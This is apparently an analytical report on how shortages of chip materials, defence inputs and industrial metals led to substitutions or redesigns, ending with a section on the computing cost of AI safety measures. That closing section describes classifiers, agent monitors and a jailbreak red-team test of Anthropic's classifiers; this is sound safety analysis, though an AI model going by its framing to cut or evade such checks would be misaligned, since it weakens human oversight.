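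American helium replaced much of what Asia had bought from Qatar, according to customs data described in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The American share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4 percent in 2025 to nearly 60 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site. Taiwan therefore still depends largely on one country, now the United States instead of Qatar.

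The helium shortage continues. The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) estimates that Qatar's gas exports in November were about half their pre-war level, and repairs will take three to five years. Two other governments made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and China temporarily banned them in the summer, according to Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*. In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal finance, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report*.

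Newer chips may also need more helium. Business Today quotes an estimate that each 2-nanometre wafer takes around 240 litres of liquid helium, compared with 8 to 10 for the much older 45-nanometre generation. The trend is plausible, but the unit must be wrong. A litre of liquid helium becomes about 750 litres of gas, so at that rate TSMC's 3nm production alone would use more helium than the world produces. The estimate probably refers to litres of gas.

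### Why so little chip output was lost

| Material | Supplier affected | Duration | What buyers fell back on | Known effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-glass | Nittobo, about 90% of supply | Nearly three years so far | Reserved supply, longer waits | Slower growth, amount unknown |
| Gallium and germanium | China, 99% of primary gallium | US ban in force for 11 months | Third countries | No known loss of AI chips |
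| Three chip and display materials | Japan, dominant in all three | Licences from 2019 to 2023 | Licences, stocks, Korean suppliers | No major loss known |
| Neon | Ukraine, a leading purifier | From early 2022 | Stocks, other producers, recycling | No major loss known |
| Pure quartz | Two companies in Spruce Pine | Weeks | Stocks | None known |
| Helium | Qatar, about a third of supply | Nine months so far | Caverns, American gas, outbidding others | Trouble at some smaller firms |

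Stocks go further than one might expect when only part of the supply disappears. Suppose that a chipmaker has enough of a material for S months, loses a fraction f of its normal supply and replaces a fraction r from elsewhere. As long as f is larger than r, the stock lasts for T months:

$$T = \frac{S}{f - r}$$

A factory with three months of stock stops after three months if its supply is cut off completely. If it loses 88 percent of its normal supply but finds replacements equal to 60 percent of that supply, the same stock lasts almost eleven months. If it can replace everything it lost, the stock never runs out. Shortages are also easier to manage when the quantities needed are small, because a company can store a year's supply of a metal such as germanium in very little space and send more by air.

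The effect of a shortage also depends on how easily another supplier can replace the material. Purified helium from Texas is the same as purified helium from Qatar, so a factory that switches suppliers only needs to check the purity and arrange delivery. T-glass depends on Nittobo's recipe and methods, and a rival's cloth behaves differently in the package. In their study of natural disasters, Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers lost far more sales when the supplier that was hit made differentiated goods. This may be why the chip industry got through the loss of a third of the world's helium more easily than a shortage of glass cloth, even though nobody had cut off the cloth supply.

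The short interruptions are poor evidence of what would happen in a long one. A factory that can run on its stock for six weeks does not have to find a substitute, so its survival doesn't show whether one exists. No redesigns followed the Spruce Pine flood, but that was almost certain given how little time there was.

A longer cut-off might also spread to other countries. The helium shortage began with one country, but Russia and China then limited their exports, and other governments might do the same in a more serious shortage. Chipmakers could outbid other users only while there was enough helium for the whole chip industry. If supply fell below about a quarter of its normal level, they would have to outbid one another, and some factories would stop.

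Shortages should, in theory, also become easier to cope with over time. Of these shortages, only the T-glass one has lasted long enough to show how quickly that happens, and nearly three years after it began, buyers still depend on the same company.

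## Defence procurement: three cases of a scarce or single-source input

Chipmakers got through the neon and helium shortages without redesigning their chips, but German engineers in the Second World War had to redesign a jet engine because they couldn't get enough of the metals in the first version. The engine is an unusually good test of how scarcity changes a design, because the same team had already built a version with no limit on materials.

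The American military has more recently had two related problems: its reliance on a single chip foundry and the discovery of Chinese metal in the magnets of its F-35 fighters. It dealt with both mainly through contracts, waivers and new rules.

### The Jumo 004 jet engine

Junkers first ran the Jumo 004 jet engine in 1940, and it later powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. In a jet engine, the turbine blades spin thousands of times a minute in hot combustion gas. Metal under that heat and load slowly stretches, and alloys rich in nickel or cobalt resist this far better than ordinary steel. For Frank Whittle's jet engine, British metallurgists developed the Nimonic alloys, which typically contain more than 50 percent nickel and 20 percent chromium.

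Anselm Franz, who led the Junkers team, used nickel, cobalt and molybdenum freely in the first version, the 004A. Germany could not spare that much of these metals for mass production, so he redesigned the engine to use as little of them as possible. His team made the combustion chambers and other hot parts from mild steel, which contains almost no other metals, and coated them with aluminium for protection. They made the turbine blades from Cromadur, an alloy from the steelmaker Krupp that needed chromium but no nickel.

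Steel blades had to be kept cooler than nickel ones, so Junkers folded and welded sheet metal into hollow blades and blew air from the compressor through them. This left less air to produce thrust, but it allowed Junkers to use a weaker metal in the turbine.

| | 004A (early) | 004B (production) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot parts | Nickel, cobalt and molybdenum alloys | Mild steel with an aluminium coating |
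| Turbine blades | No limit on scarce metals | 12% chromium, 18% manganese, 70% iron |
| Weight | About 845 kg | 745 kg |
| Endurance on test | 10 hours (December 1941) | 100 hours, several times (1943) |
| Life in service | Powered only prototypes | 10 to 25 hours |

A careful pilot could perhaps double the 10 to 25 hours, and other accounts give 30 to 50 hours between major overhauls. The engine wore out quickly by any of these figures, and the steel was only one cause. If a pilot opened the throttle too fast, fuel reached the combustion chambers before the airflow had increased, and the gas became hot enough to damage the blades. Stones sucked in from the runway also damaged the compressor.

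In 1943 turbine blades also began to break. The Junkers engineers searched for flaws in the metal, but the vibration specialist Max Bentele found that the engine's normal running speed matched one of the blades' natural frequencies. Junkers fixed the problem by making the blades a millimetre shorter and more tapered, and by lowering the engine's speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute.

The 1943 tests are another reason to doubt that the new materials alone explain the engines' short service lives. The 004B passed several 100-hour runs and ran 50 hours between overhauls, much longer than most engines lasted in service. The test engines may have had better steel than those built in the last year of the war, or solid blades, since the air-cooled hollow blades were introduced with a later variant. BMW's rival engine, also made in Germany, ran about 50 hours between overhauls.

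Poor materials were probably a major reason for the engine's short life, but the evidence doesn't show how much of it they caused. Nobody knows how long the 004A would have lasted in a squadron, so there is no baseline for comparison. The causes also overlap, because nickel blades would have survived more of the overheating that hasty pilots caused.

In return, Junkers got an engine it could build in large numbers. Each one took 375 hours of labour, compared with 1,400 for the BMW 801 piston engine, and factories could do much of the sheet-metal work with tools for making car bodies. With a life of 25 hours, the engine took 15 hours of labour for every hour of running. The BMW 801 would have had to run for 93 hours to match that ratio, leaving overhauls aside. Production reached 1,500 engines a month by the end of the war. Full production had begun only in early 1944, but the vibration trouble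 and other engineering problems explain much of that delay.

The engine's steel blades were a stopgap, but its air cooling remained useful after the shortage ended. Jet engine makers today use nickel alloys for turbine blades, and they still cool the hottest ones with air from the compressor because cooling helps even with the best metals.

### The Pentagon's trusted foundry

Someone at the factory could sabotage a custom military chip by altering its circuit, or could copy the design, so the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wanted its most sensitive chips from plants whose people and procedures it had vetted. In 2004 it started the Trusted Foundry Program with IBM, the only American company that could make leading-edge chips (those with features of 90 nanometres or smaller) on those terms, according to Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony for the Government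 Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of which could manufacture chips, but none at the leading edge.

The programme guarded against tampering and leaks, but it had no plan for losing IBM. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had urged the Pentagon to secure its chip supply before problems with each source became emergencies. At the House Armed Services Committee's 2015 hearing, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security*, officials said that IBM had been the only bidder for the latest contract and had agreed to just one year at a time, with ten options to renew.

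IBM had good reason to keep its commitment short. One official testified that IBM expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping its chip business. The Pentagon was spending about $65 million a year on trusted chip services from all its contractors, so its orders were very unlikely to change IBM's decision. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. The transfer was complete by July 2015.

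The Pentagon had several alternatives, none of them attractive:

| Alternative | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Build or upgrade an American plant for 65 to 45 nm chips | $500 million to $2 billion, for a process already behind the leading edge |
| Redesign the chips for another foundry | Years of work, and no other trusted foundry at the leading edge |
| Buy a lifetime's supply of each chip | Programmes must predict decades of demand and pay in advance |
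| Use commercial reconfigurable chips | Manufacturers made them abroad, outside the trusted system |

A survey found that 139 military and intelligence programmes used the former IBM plants, 120 of which required trusted production. An official told the hearing that losing access would cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion. In written answers afterwards, he and a colleague put the effect at hundreds of millions of dollars, which they called a rough estimate. Both figures are unaudited estimates of a loss that the Pentagon was trying to avoid.

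The Pentagon kept buying from the same plants under their new owner. It moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries, securing access until June 2017 with an option to extend, and gave the plants interim accreditation. It also asked its programmes to budget for buying a lifetime supply of chips whose availability was at risk, and worked to transfer some of IBM's designs and methods to other foundries. Mak told the committee she was not convinced the agreements would guarantee supply even for the next year. Her caution was reasonable at the time, but the programme was still running in 2024.

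### The price of trusted chips

The Pentagon told the House Armed Services Committee that it paid about as much for chips from trusted plants as a commercial customer would pay for a similarly small order. The bigger drawback was performance. By 2015 makers of reconfigurable chips were using 28- and 14-nanometre processes, and the commercial industry was moving to 10. Intel and Samsung had state-of-the-art plants in the United States, but neither belonged to the trusted programme.

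Weapons designers could work around the gap to some extent. For example, they could put a commercial chip in a less critical part of the system and add sensors to shut that part down if the chip behaved abnormally. Some military equipment doesn't benefit from the newest manufacturing processes, and certain analogue circuits perform worse when made with them. But radar and electronic warfare systems must analyse large amounts of data in real time, and drones and soldiers' equipment need powerful chips that are small and light. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) warns that concern over supply-chain security has been pushing the Pentagon towards being years or even decades behind.

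If the Pentagon could verify the chips themselves instead of vetting the factory, it would have many more suppliers to choose from. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who ran such checks, said at the 2015 hearing that a saboteur might need only about 1,000 transistors. The largest commercial chip then had 20 billion. Hamilton also said that "we can't really test our way out of this problem", because the military uses far too many chips to examine them all. Checking is cheaper if the contractor hands over the design files, but manufacturers of commercial chips usually keep these to themselves.

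The Pentagon was also funding research into ways to make untrusted factories less dangerous. These included splitting a design so that different plants make different parts of it, putting sensors inside the chip to reveal tampering, and using design methods that make it easier to move production from one foundry to another. If these methods worked, a shortage of trusted suppliers would change the design of the chip, since engineers would have to build in ways to check it.

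The Pentagon has since moved further in this direction with its Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance programme, which is meant to let it use a wider range of commercial plants. It was already buying most of its chips outside the trusted supply chain, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), which discusses an independent review of the risks.

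Chips for military AI are the hardest to fit into the old system. The National Academies found in 2024 that most of the advanced chips military AI needs came from foreign-owned plants abroad, which Pentagon policy did not allow the department to use. They recommended that the Pentagon accept more risk and become a "fast follower", adopting new commercial chips as soon as they come out. That would bring its designs closer to the leading edge but make it more dependent on the few companies that make such chips.

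### The F-35's magnets

The F-35 case concerned a much smaller part. Each aircraft has a Honeywell turbomachine that starts the main engine, provides emergency power and supplies compressed air for cooling. The turbomachine contains a magnet made of cobalt and samarium, a rare earth. American law requires such metals in weapons to come from the United States or certain friendly countries. On 19 August 2022 the Pentagon's contract agency reported that the alloy came from China, according to Defense Daily.

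Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, had not bought the alloy itself. It came from a fifth-tier supplier, several contracts removed from Lockheed, according to Navy Times' *DoD inks waiver for deliveries of F-35s halted over Chinese material* (2022). *F-35s all contain banned China-made alloy, Pentagon says* reports that the magnet had been part of the aircraft since 2003. All of the roughly 850 F-35s delivered before deliveries were halted contained the Chinese material, according to Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis*.

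On 7 September the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because a magnet in the aircraft contained a Chinese alloy. A spokesman quoted in Bloomberg News' *F-35 Deliveries Halted Over Use of Chinese Alloy, Pentagon Says* said the magnet created no safety, security or performance risk. Lockheed kept assembling aircraft at the usual rate, and 18 were waiting when deliveries resumed.

Deliveries of new F-35s resumed because the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, signed a national security waiver. It took effect on 8 October and covered 126 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets*. Honeywell had already found another source for the magnet alloy and expected to supply new parts from November. Aircraft already in service kept their old magnets.

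The stoppage lasted a month, and a replacement was ready less than three months after the 19 August report. Honeywell changed suppliers but kept the same type of magnet. Replacing the metal itself could have been much harder, since some of the restricted metals have few or no substitutes, according to GAO's *Specialty Metals* (2014).

The Pentagon had already granted six such waivers between 2009 and 2014, five of them for samarium-cobalt magnets. Most of those magnets needed a waiver because Congress had tightened the rules. Until 2008 the law allowed small amounts of foreign metal in electronic components, and the Pentagon had applied that exception to magnets. The law that removed the exception also created the waiver. The Pentagon lists the F-35, the F-16, the B-1B bomber and two types of missile among the programmes that received waivers.

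The GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon share information about these waivers so that other programmes and suppliers could look for the same problem. The Pentagon agreed, but the F-35 needed another waiver eight years later. Waivers allow aircraft to be delivered, but they also remove much of the pressure on contractors to find out where their metals come from.

The same solution might not work today. In 2022, China was willing to sell the alloy, but the United States was refusing to buy it. The current US statute still restricts samarium-cobalt magnets from China and will add gallium and germanium on 18 December 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). China now also requires export licences for samarium and several other rare earths. If it refused one, a waiver of American law would not be enough to obtain the metal.

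### Why only the engine's design had to change

| | Jumo 004 | Trusted foundry | F-35 magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could another supplier provide the same input? | Not in the quantities needed | Not soon, under the Pentagon's rules | Yes, within three months |
| How urgent was it? | Germany was at war | Ten years of warning, then about nine months | 18 aircraft were waiting |
| What approval did a replacement need? | Engine tests, with a short life accepted | New design and testing for each chip | New source of the same alloy |
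| What changed? | Materials and blades | Owner, contract and later the security checks | Supplier |
| Main cost | Service life | Slower access to new chips | A month's delay |

Junkers faced a physical shortage because Germany did not have the nickel. The Pentagon's shortages came largely from its own rules. Many companies could make its chips or sell it magnets, but it accepted only some of them, often for good reasons, and it could relax a rule when the shortage became too expensive. Chinese AI developers are also short of chips because of a rule, but they cannot relax it because another government wrote it, so their shortage is more like the German one.

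Urgency made Germany accept an engine that wore out in a few dozen hours, which was perhaps tolerable because the fighter might not survive much longer than that. For the F-35, urgency led the Pentagon to keep the existing design, since a waiver was much faster than any alternative. A deadline therefore encourages redesign only if nobody can get the original part.

Strict testing generally favours the old design. Each new chip in a weapon would have had to be developed and tested, so the Pentagon preferred to keep the old plants open. For much the same reason, substrate makers have kept waiting for Nittobo's T-glass.

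### Differences between weapons and accelerators

The Pentagon needs small numbers of chips, often for decades, because it keeps weapons in service that long. The commercial industry moves to a new process about every two years, so the Pentagon worries about who will make an old chip in twenty years. An accelerator maker designs a new product every year or two and can therefore adapt to a shortage in the next one without reopening a finished design.

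High volume also makes redesign cheaper per unit, so a design change that makes no sense for a weapon may be an easy decision for Nvidia. Hamilton cited an estimate that a custom chip on a 10-nanometre process cost more than $300 million to design. At $300 million, that is $300 each over a million accelerators but $300,000 each over a thousand missiles, which few military programmes could afford.

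Accelerator makers also have far more influence over their suppliers than the Pentagon has over chip makers. The Pentagon accounts for less than 1 percent of the chip market, and the National Academies report that leading chip firms sometimes avoid its business. Nvidia buys most of the world's HBM and persuaded memory makers to redesign their products for it. IBM could drop the Pentagon's trusted business without losing much revenue, but no memory maker could do the same with Nvidia's.

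However, small orders are easier to fill in a shortage. A foundry can make the Pentagon's chips with a tiny part of its capacity, and a programme may be able to buy all it will ever need in a single order. Nvidia can't do the same with HBM, because its own demand is a large part of why HBM is scarce, and any it stockpiled would be out of date within a few years.

In this respect Nvidia is more like Junkers than the Pentagon, because both companies wanted to make a new product in large numbers and needed more of an input than anyone could supply. Junkers accepted engines that wore out sooner so that it could build more of them, and Nvidia has reportedly considered putting less memory in its accelerators for the same reason. But Nvidia has much less freedom to sell a worse product than a wartime engine maker did, because its customers expect their chips to run for years and can compare them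 with AMD's.

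## Civil industries: how scarce metals and chips changed products

Junkers could sell an engine that wore out in 25 hours because its customer was losing a war, but a civilian manufacturer that runs short of a material or chip has to change its product in a way that customers will still pay for. Manufacturers had to do this during shortages of cobalt in the late 1970s, rhenium in the 2000s, rare earths in 2010 and 2011, and car chips from 2021.

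### Cobalt after the fighting in Zaire

Cobalt helps alloys withstand heat and makes magnets stronger. In 1977 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, produced 47 percent of the world's cobalt, nearly all of it around the town of Kolwezi, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament. Insurgents occupied Kolwezi for about two weeks in May 1978. Within seven months, the average spot price of cobalt rose from $8 to $45 a pound, according to *Global trends affecting the supply security of cobalt* (2017) in Mining Engineering.

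The fighting removed very little cobalt from the market. Shedd notes in *Cobalt*, a US Geological Survey price history, that Zaire produced more that year than the year before. But American demand had risen by about 15 percent, the US government had stopped selling cobalt from its stockpile, and the main supplier was limiting customers to 70 percent of their 1977 purchases. Chin, Betts and colleagues (1979) collect the views of magnet makers and users in *Impact of Recent Cobalt Supply Situation on Magnetic Materials and Applications*. Betts, of the magnet maker Hitachi Magnetics, said the company could always get enough cobalt if it paid about $15 a pound above the producers' price. The crisis is therefore better evidence of how manufacturers respond to a high price than of what they do when a material runs out.

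Alnico 5, the most common permanent-magnet alloy, was 24 percent cobalt. In about a year, cobalt producers raised their price from $6.85 to $25 a pound, which raised the cost of the cobalt in a pound of Alnico 5 from $1.64 to $6. Loudspeaker manufacturers switched to ferrite, a cobalt-free ceramic that some of them had used since the late 1950s. Betts expected 70 percent of the loudspeaker designs that had used Alnico to switch by the end of 1979. According to *Cobalt* (Barbera, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, virtually all car radios contained ceramic magnets by 1980.

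Ferrite provides about 64 percent as much magnetic energy as the same volume of Alnico 5, so an equally powerful magnet has to be about 1.6 times as large. Ferrite also weakens more as it warms. A loudspeaker usually has room for a larger magnet, but an electricity meter needs one that stays equally strong in summer and winter for decades. The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had no proven replacement for the Alnico in its meters.

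Some magnets used less cobalt even though their alloy contained a higher percentage of it. Samarium-cobalt is about 65 percent cobalt, but a magnet made from it could be a quarter of the size of one made from Alnico 5. Betts calculated that the smaller magnet would need less than two-thirds as much cobalt.

The Bell System, which ran most American telephone networks, was testing a new magnet alloy in its telephone receivers, of which its manufacturer made ten million a year. The new alloy contained 10.5 percent cobalt instead of 12. Bell had started looking for a replacement in late 1975, before the crisis, because the old alloy was expensive to shape. The shortage gave it another reason to finish the work.

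Cobalt was a much smaller part of the cost of a jet engine. A military engine contained about 900 pounds of it, worth $22,500 at $25 a pound, and sold for $3 million to $4 million. The price rise alone gave engine makers little reason to change their alloys, but they couldn't build engines without the metal. They quickly reduced waste and recycled more scrap. They also "rediscovered" older alloys with little or no cobalt, but had to test even these extensively and didn't finish introducing them until 1981. They were only beginning to use newly developed alloys in 1982.

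NASA began a programme to help engine makers use less cobalt and other scarce metals. Laboratory studies suggested that engine makers could roughly halve the cobalt in some alloys with little loss of performance, according to *Evaluation of mechanical properties of a low-cobalt wrought superalloy*, which describes tests of one such alloy at four engine makers. A new engine material could take six to nine years to develop and qualify, and much of the financial reason for it could disappear in that time. By 1983 the average price of cobalt had fallen to $5.76 a pound, about the same as in 1977.

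Barbera estimated how much cobalt each industry would have used in 1976–1980 if its use had kept pace with production as it did in 1971–1975, and compared this with what the industry actually used:

| Use | Estimated reduction | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | 38% | Less cobalt per unit of output |
| Machinery | 24% | About 7% cobalt in hard cutting materials, down from 10% |
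| Magnets | 22% | Ferrite instead of Alnico |
| Paint | 15% | Partly a trend towards water-based paint |
| Jet engines and other turbines | 10% | Less waste, more recycling, older alloys |
| Chemical catalysts | 6% | Research into recovering used cobalt |
| All uses | 19% | |

The method attributes the whole reduction to price, although some of it, as in paint, probably had other causes. Barbera also estimated that a 1 percent price rise reduces the use of cobalt in magnets by 0.12 percent in the short run and 0.41 percent in the long run, which fits the theory that substitution becomes easier with time. For engines the figures are 0.03 and 0.17 percent, but neither is statistically significant.

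His long-run figure for all uses together is 0.32 percent. If that held for a price rise from $5.50 to $25, cobalt use would eventually fall by 38 percent, twice the reduction in the table. The table's period includes two years before the crisis, and slow users such as engine makers were still adapting when the period ended.

Some of the savings did not last. Mining Engineering reports that manufacturers later put cobalt back into certain products, or gradually increased it, to improve performance. In the early 1980s industry representatives thought cobalt use in engines might fall by 50 to 80 percent by 2000, but Shedd's history, which runs to 1998, still lists heat-resistant alloys as the largest use of cobalt. Engine makers evidently still needed cobalt, although they may have used less per engine, since aviation had also grown.

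### Rhenium in turbine blades

Rhenium helps nickel turbine blades resist slow stretching in the heat of a jet engine. In the late 2000s its price approached $10,000 a kilogram, almost ten times the 2005 level, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal. General Electric had no shortage at the time, but an executive named Schafrik told the magazine that the company was acting because it expected to build more engines and expected other industries to need more rhenium.

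GE developed two new alloys. N515 contains 1.5 percent rhenium, half the usual amount for its class, and N500 contains none. These figures come from Lipmann Walton, a metal trader that had an interest in demand for rhenium and disputed how far GE could do without it. At a rhenium price of $10,000 a kilogram, reducing the content from 3 to 1.5 percent saves $150 per kilogram of alloy. It also lets GE make twice as many blades from the same amount of rhenium.

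GE used N515 for turbine blades, which are under great stress as they spin, and the rhenium-free alloy only for stationary parts such as nozzles and shrouds. GE said that both matched or improved on the properties of the alloys they replaced. *Rhenium reduction* (2010), a paper by three of its materials scientists, makes a similar claim for the new blade alloy. The comparison is GE's own, but an engine maker would take a serious risk by exaggerating the strength of its blades.

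Development took two years, partly because GE could search a large database of alloys it had already studied. Certifying a new alloy for flight is a further step that is slow and expensive. Recycling was easier to start. GE melted clean casting scrap into new alloy and recovered rhenium from used metal that was too contaminated to melt directly.

Unlike engine makers in the cobalt crisis, GE's engineers had time to act before anyone ran short. If the new blade alloy is as good as GE claims, the company also had no reason to return to the old one when rhenium became cheaper.

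### Rare earths in 2010 and 2011

China stopped shipping rare earths to Japan in 2010 after a Chinese trawler and the Japanese coast guard clashed in disputed waters. One of these metals, dysprosium, helps the strong magnets in electric motors stay magnetised when hot. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risk of demand destruction*. The consultancy points out that the price began rising months before China stopped the shipments, so the dispute can explain only part of the increase.

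Manufacturers found ways to use less rare earth material. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* reports that magnet makers changed their alloys, some switched to other technologies, and oil refineries temporarily used different catalysts. It also says that Chinese miners smuggled rare earths out through neighbouring countries because Beijing could not police thousands of small mines. Human Progress promotes an optimistic view of resource scarcity, and the article does not measure how much each change contributed.

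Magnet makers can use much less dysprosium by adding it to a finished magnet instead of mixing it into the whole alloy. A magnet consists of tiny crystal grains, and it starts to lose its magnetism mainly at the surfaces of those grains. When the manufacturer coats the magnet with dysprosium and heats it, the dysprosium spreads along the boundaries between the grains, where it best protects against this loss.

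Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, argue that estimates of what an embargo costs its target are unreliable if they ignore how the market adjusts. They chose China's 2010 embargo on Japan because it looked like a case in which sanctions should work very well. They found many adjustments between China's decision and Japan's response that reduced the cost to Japan. If buyers could adjust even under these conditions, a supplier's market share is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

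The embargo may have helped some of the industries it threatened. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* combines data on China's 2010 restrictions with a model of international trade, and finds that restricting an input can lead foreign industries to develop better technology, sometimes leaving them stronger than before. Critics of American chip controls make much the same argument about China.

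The main objection is that China still dominates refining, according to Akimitsu's figures, and could use mineral controls as a bargaining tool again in 2025. Buyers had become less vulnerable to an embargo like the one in 2010, but they had not found another place to refine most of their metal.

Successful substitution may have contributed to this. According to Human Progress, substitution reduced demand before new mines could reach full production, and prices soon returned to roughly their earlier level. A mine or refinery planned at the height of the boom then had to compete with cheap Chinese metal. The adjustment Gholz and Hughes describe could therefore protect Japan from one embargo but make it less profitable to prepare for another.

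### Cars without some of their chips

Car sales fell early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and consumer electronics makers, cloud companies and telecommunications firms took up the chip supply that carmakers weren't using. When car buyers returned, carmakers couldn't get enough chips. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that the industry lost production of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. S&P compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of planned production, so these figures depend on its assumptions about how many cars they would have built without the shortage. Statista's *Global automotive semiconductor shortage 2021* puts the 2021 loss higher, at more than 11 million.

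Even specialists underestimated the shortage. In May 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners expected the auto industry to lose production of 3.9 million vehicles that year. Later that year, its *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) raised the forecast to 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in lost revenue, or about $27,000 per vehicle. Some of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, so their share of a car's cost was a poor measure of the damage caused by running out of them.

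Carmakers responded by leaving out features. General Motors built pickup trucks without a system that saves fuel by shutting down some of the engine's cylinders, and removed heated seats and heated steering wheels from other vehicles. BMW sold cars without touchscreens, according to The Car Guide's *Chip Shortage to Cost Auto Industry $260B in 2021, Firm Predicts*. (The figure in that title appears to be the AlixPartners forecast in Canadian dollars.) S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Are infotainment and ADAS features among the biggest misses* also lists navigation systems, windscreen displays and second key fobs.

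At least eight carmakers removed features during the chip shortage, according to *Automakers Cut These Tech Features to Cope with the Chip Shortage* (2021), a post by the car-insurance company Jerry. It lists Tesla, which cut USB-C ports, and BMW and Porsche, which publicly announced cuts including touchscreens and 18-way adjustable seats.

A car still works without a heated seat or a touchscreen, so carmakers could remove these features quickly and with little new engineering. They could not remove the chips that control the engine or the airbags, and using a different chip there generally means adapting the software and testing the whole system again.

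Some carmakers also closed plants that made cheaper models and gave their chips to more expensive ones, according to Statista. If a pickup truck made a hypothetical profit of $10,000 and a small car $1,000, and both needed the same scarce chip, the manufacturer should build trucks for as long as it could sell them, even without heated seats. This changes which cars customers can buy without changing their design.

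In November 2021, while the shortage was still going on, GM reversed its decision to drop heated seats and heated steering wheels, announcing that dealers would be able to add them later. This is good evidence that GM had removed them because of the shortage and not because it thought customers didn't want them.

### How quickly products changed, and for how long

| Case | Quick changes | Slower changes | Performance lost | After supply recovered |
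|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Ferrite in loudspeakers, within about two years | New engine alloys, six to nine years | Larger, less heat-stable magnets | Some products used more cobalt again |
| Rhenium | Recycling | New alloys, two years plus certification | None, according to GE | No clear reason to switch back |
| Rare earths | Other catalysts, less metal in magnets | New mines and refineries | Not measured | China still dominated refining |
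| Car chips | Missing features, within months | New chips with adapted software | Comfort, displays, fuel economy | GM offered to add heated seats back |

The fastest changes used existing technology. Ferrite magnets had been on the market for about twenty years, and carmakers already knew how to build a car without a touchscreen. Engine makers also had older alloys available but still needed about three years, so testing can take much of the time even when a substitute exists.

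Changes seem to have lasted mainly when they didn't make products worse for customers. Manufacturers had been moving to ferrite before the crisis because it was cheap, and few people minded a slightly larger loudspeaker magnet. Cobalt returned where it improved a product, and GM planned to restore its heated seats as soon as it could. A redesign that survives a shortage may therefore be one that manufacturers would eventually have adopted anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the shortage contributed.

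### The failures that left no record

These cases probably make substitution look easier than it is, because companies can publish, patent or advertise a successful substitute but have little reason to report a failed attempt. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Strategic Materials* (1985), a report for the US Congress, warned that a shortage could make firms lose market share or leave a market for good. It also concluded that industry could adopt few of the technical alternatives to scarce metals immediately when a disruption began.

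Published accounts almost certainly overstate how often manufacturers find substitutes for scarce materials, because those that succeed are more likely to write about it. Suppose that twenty manufacturers lose access to a material. Five find a substitute and four of them publish an account, while only one of the fifteen that fail does so. A later reader would find five accounts, four of them successful, and might put the success rate at 80 percent when it was actually 25. The real proportions are unknown.

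This problem affects the 1979 magnet panel less because its members wrote during the crisis, before they knew what would work. Besides Westinghouse's meters, they mention small telephone-exchange switches in which Bell had found no substitute for the cobalt alloy. Bell expected silicon chips to replace the switches.

We therefore can't use the four cases to estimate how likely AI chip designers are to find a substitute for HBM or T-glass. The cases are more useful for estimating how long a change takes once a substitute exists, though an accelerator may be harder to change than a loudspeaker. Nvidia considered graphics memory as an alternative to HBM, but it was too slow for generating answers.

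The cobalt crisis was also easier to manage because loudspeaker makers could stop using cobalt, which left more for jet engines. HBM has no comparable group of users who could do without it.

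## What safety measures cost when computing power is scarce

An AI company that can't get enough accelerators has to decide which work to cut back. Safety work is an obvious candidate, because it runs on the same chips as the company's products but customers don't pay for it directly. How much the company would gain by cutting it depends on how much computing power it uses, and developers have published that figure for only a few safety measures.

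### The work that needs accelerators

Some safety measures run whenever somebody uses a model, so they need more computing power as usage grows. Developers use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to screen requests and answers for dangerous content such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. When a model acts on its own, for example by running programs, developers use monitors to check its reasoning and actions for signs of behavior its operators did not intend.

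The computing power needed for other safety work depends much less on the number of customers. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, and alignment researchers look for ways to train models that behave as intended. A company can delay this work until accelerators are idle, which makes it cheaper but also easier to postpone indefinitely.

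Some screening can also be delayed. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that judges content by reasoning about it. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, OpenAI sometimes runs it separately from the answer so that customers don't have to wait.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless requests.

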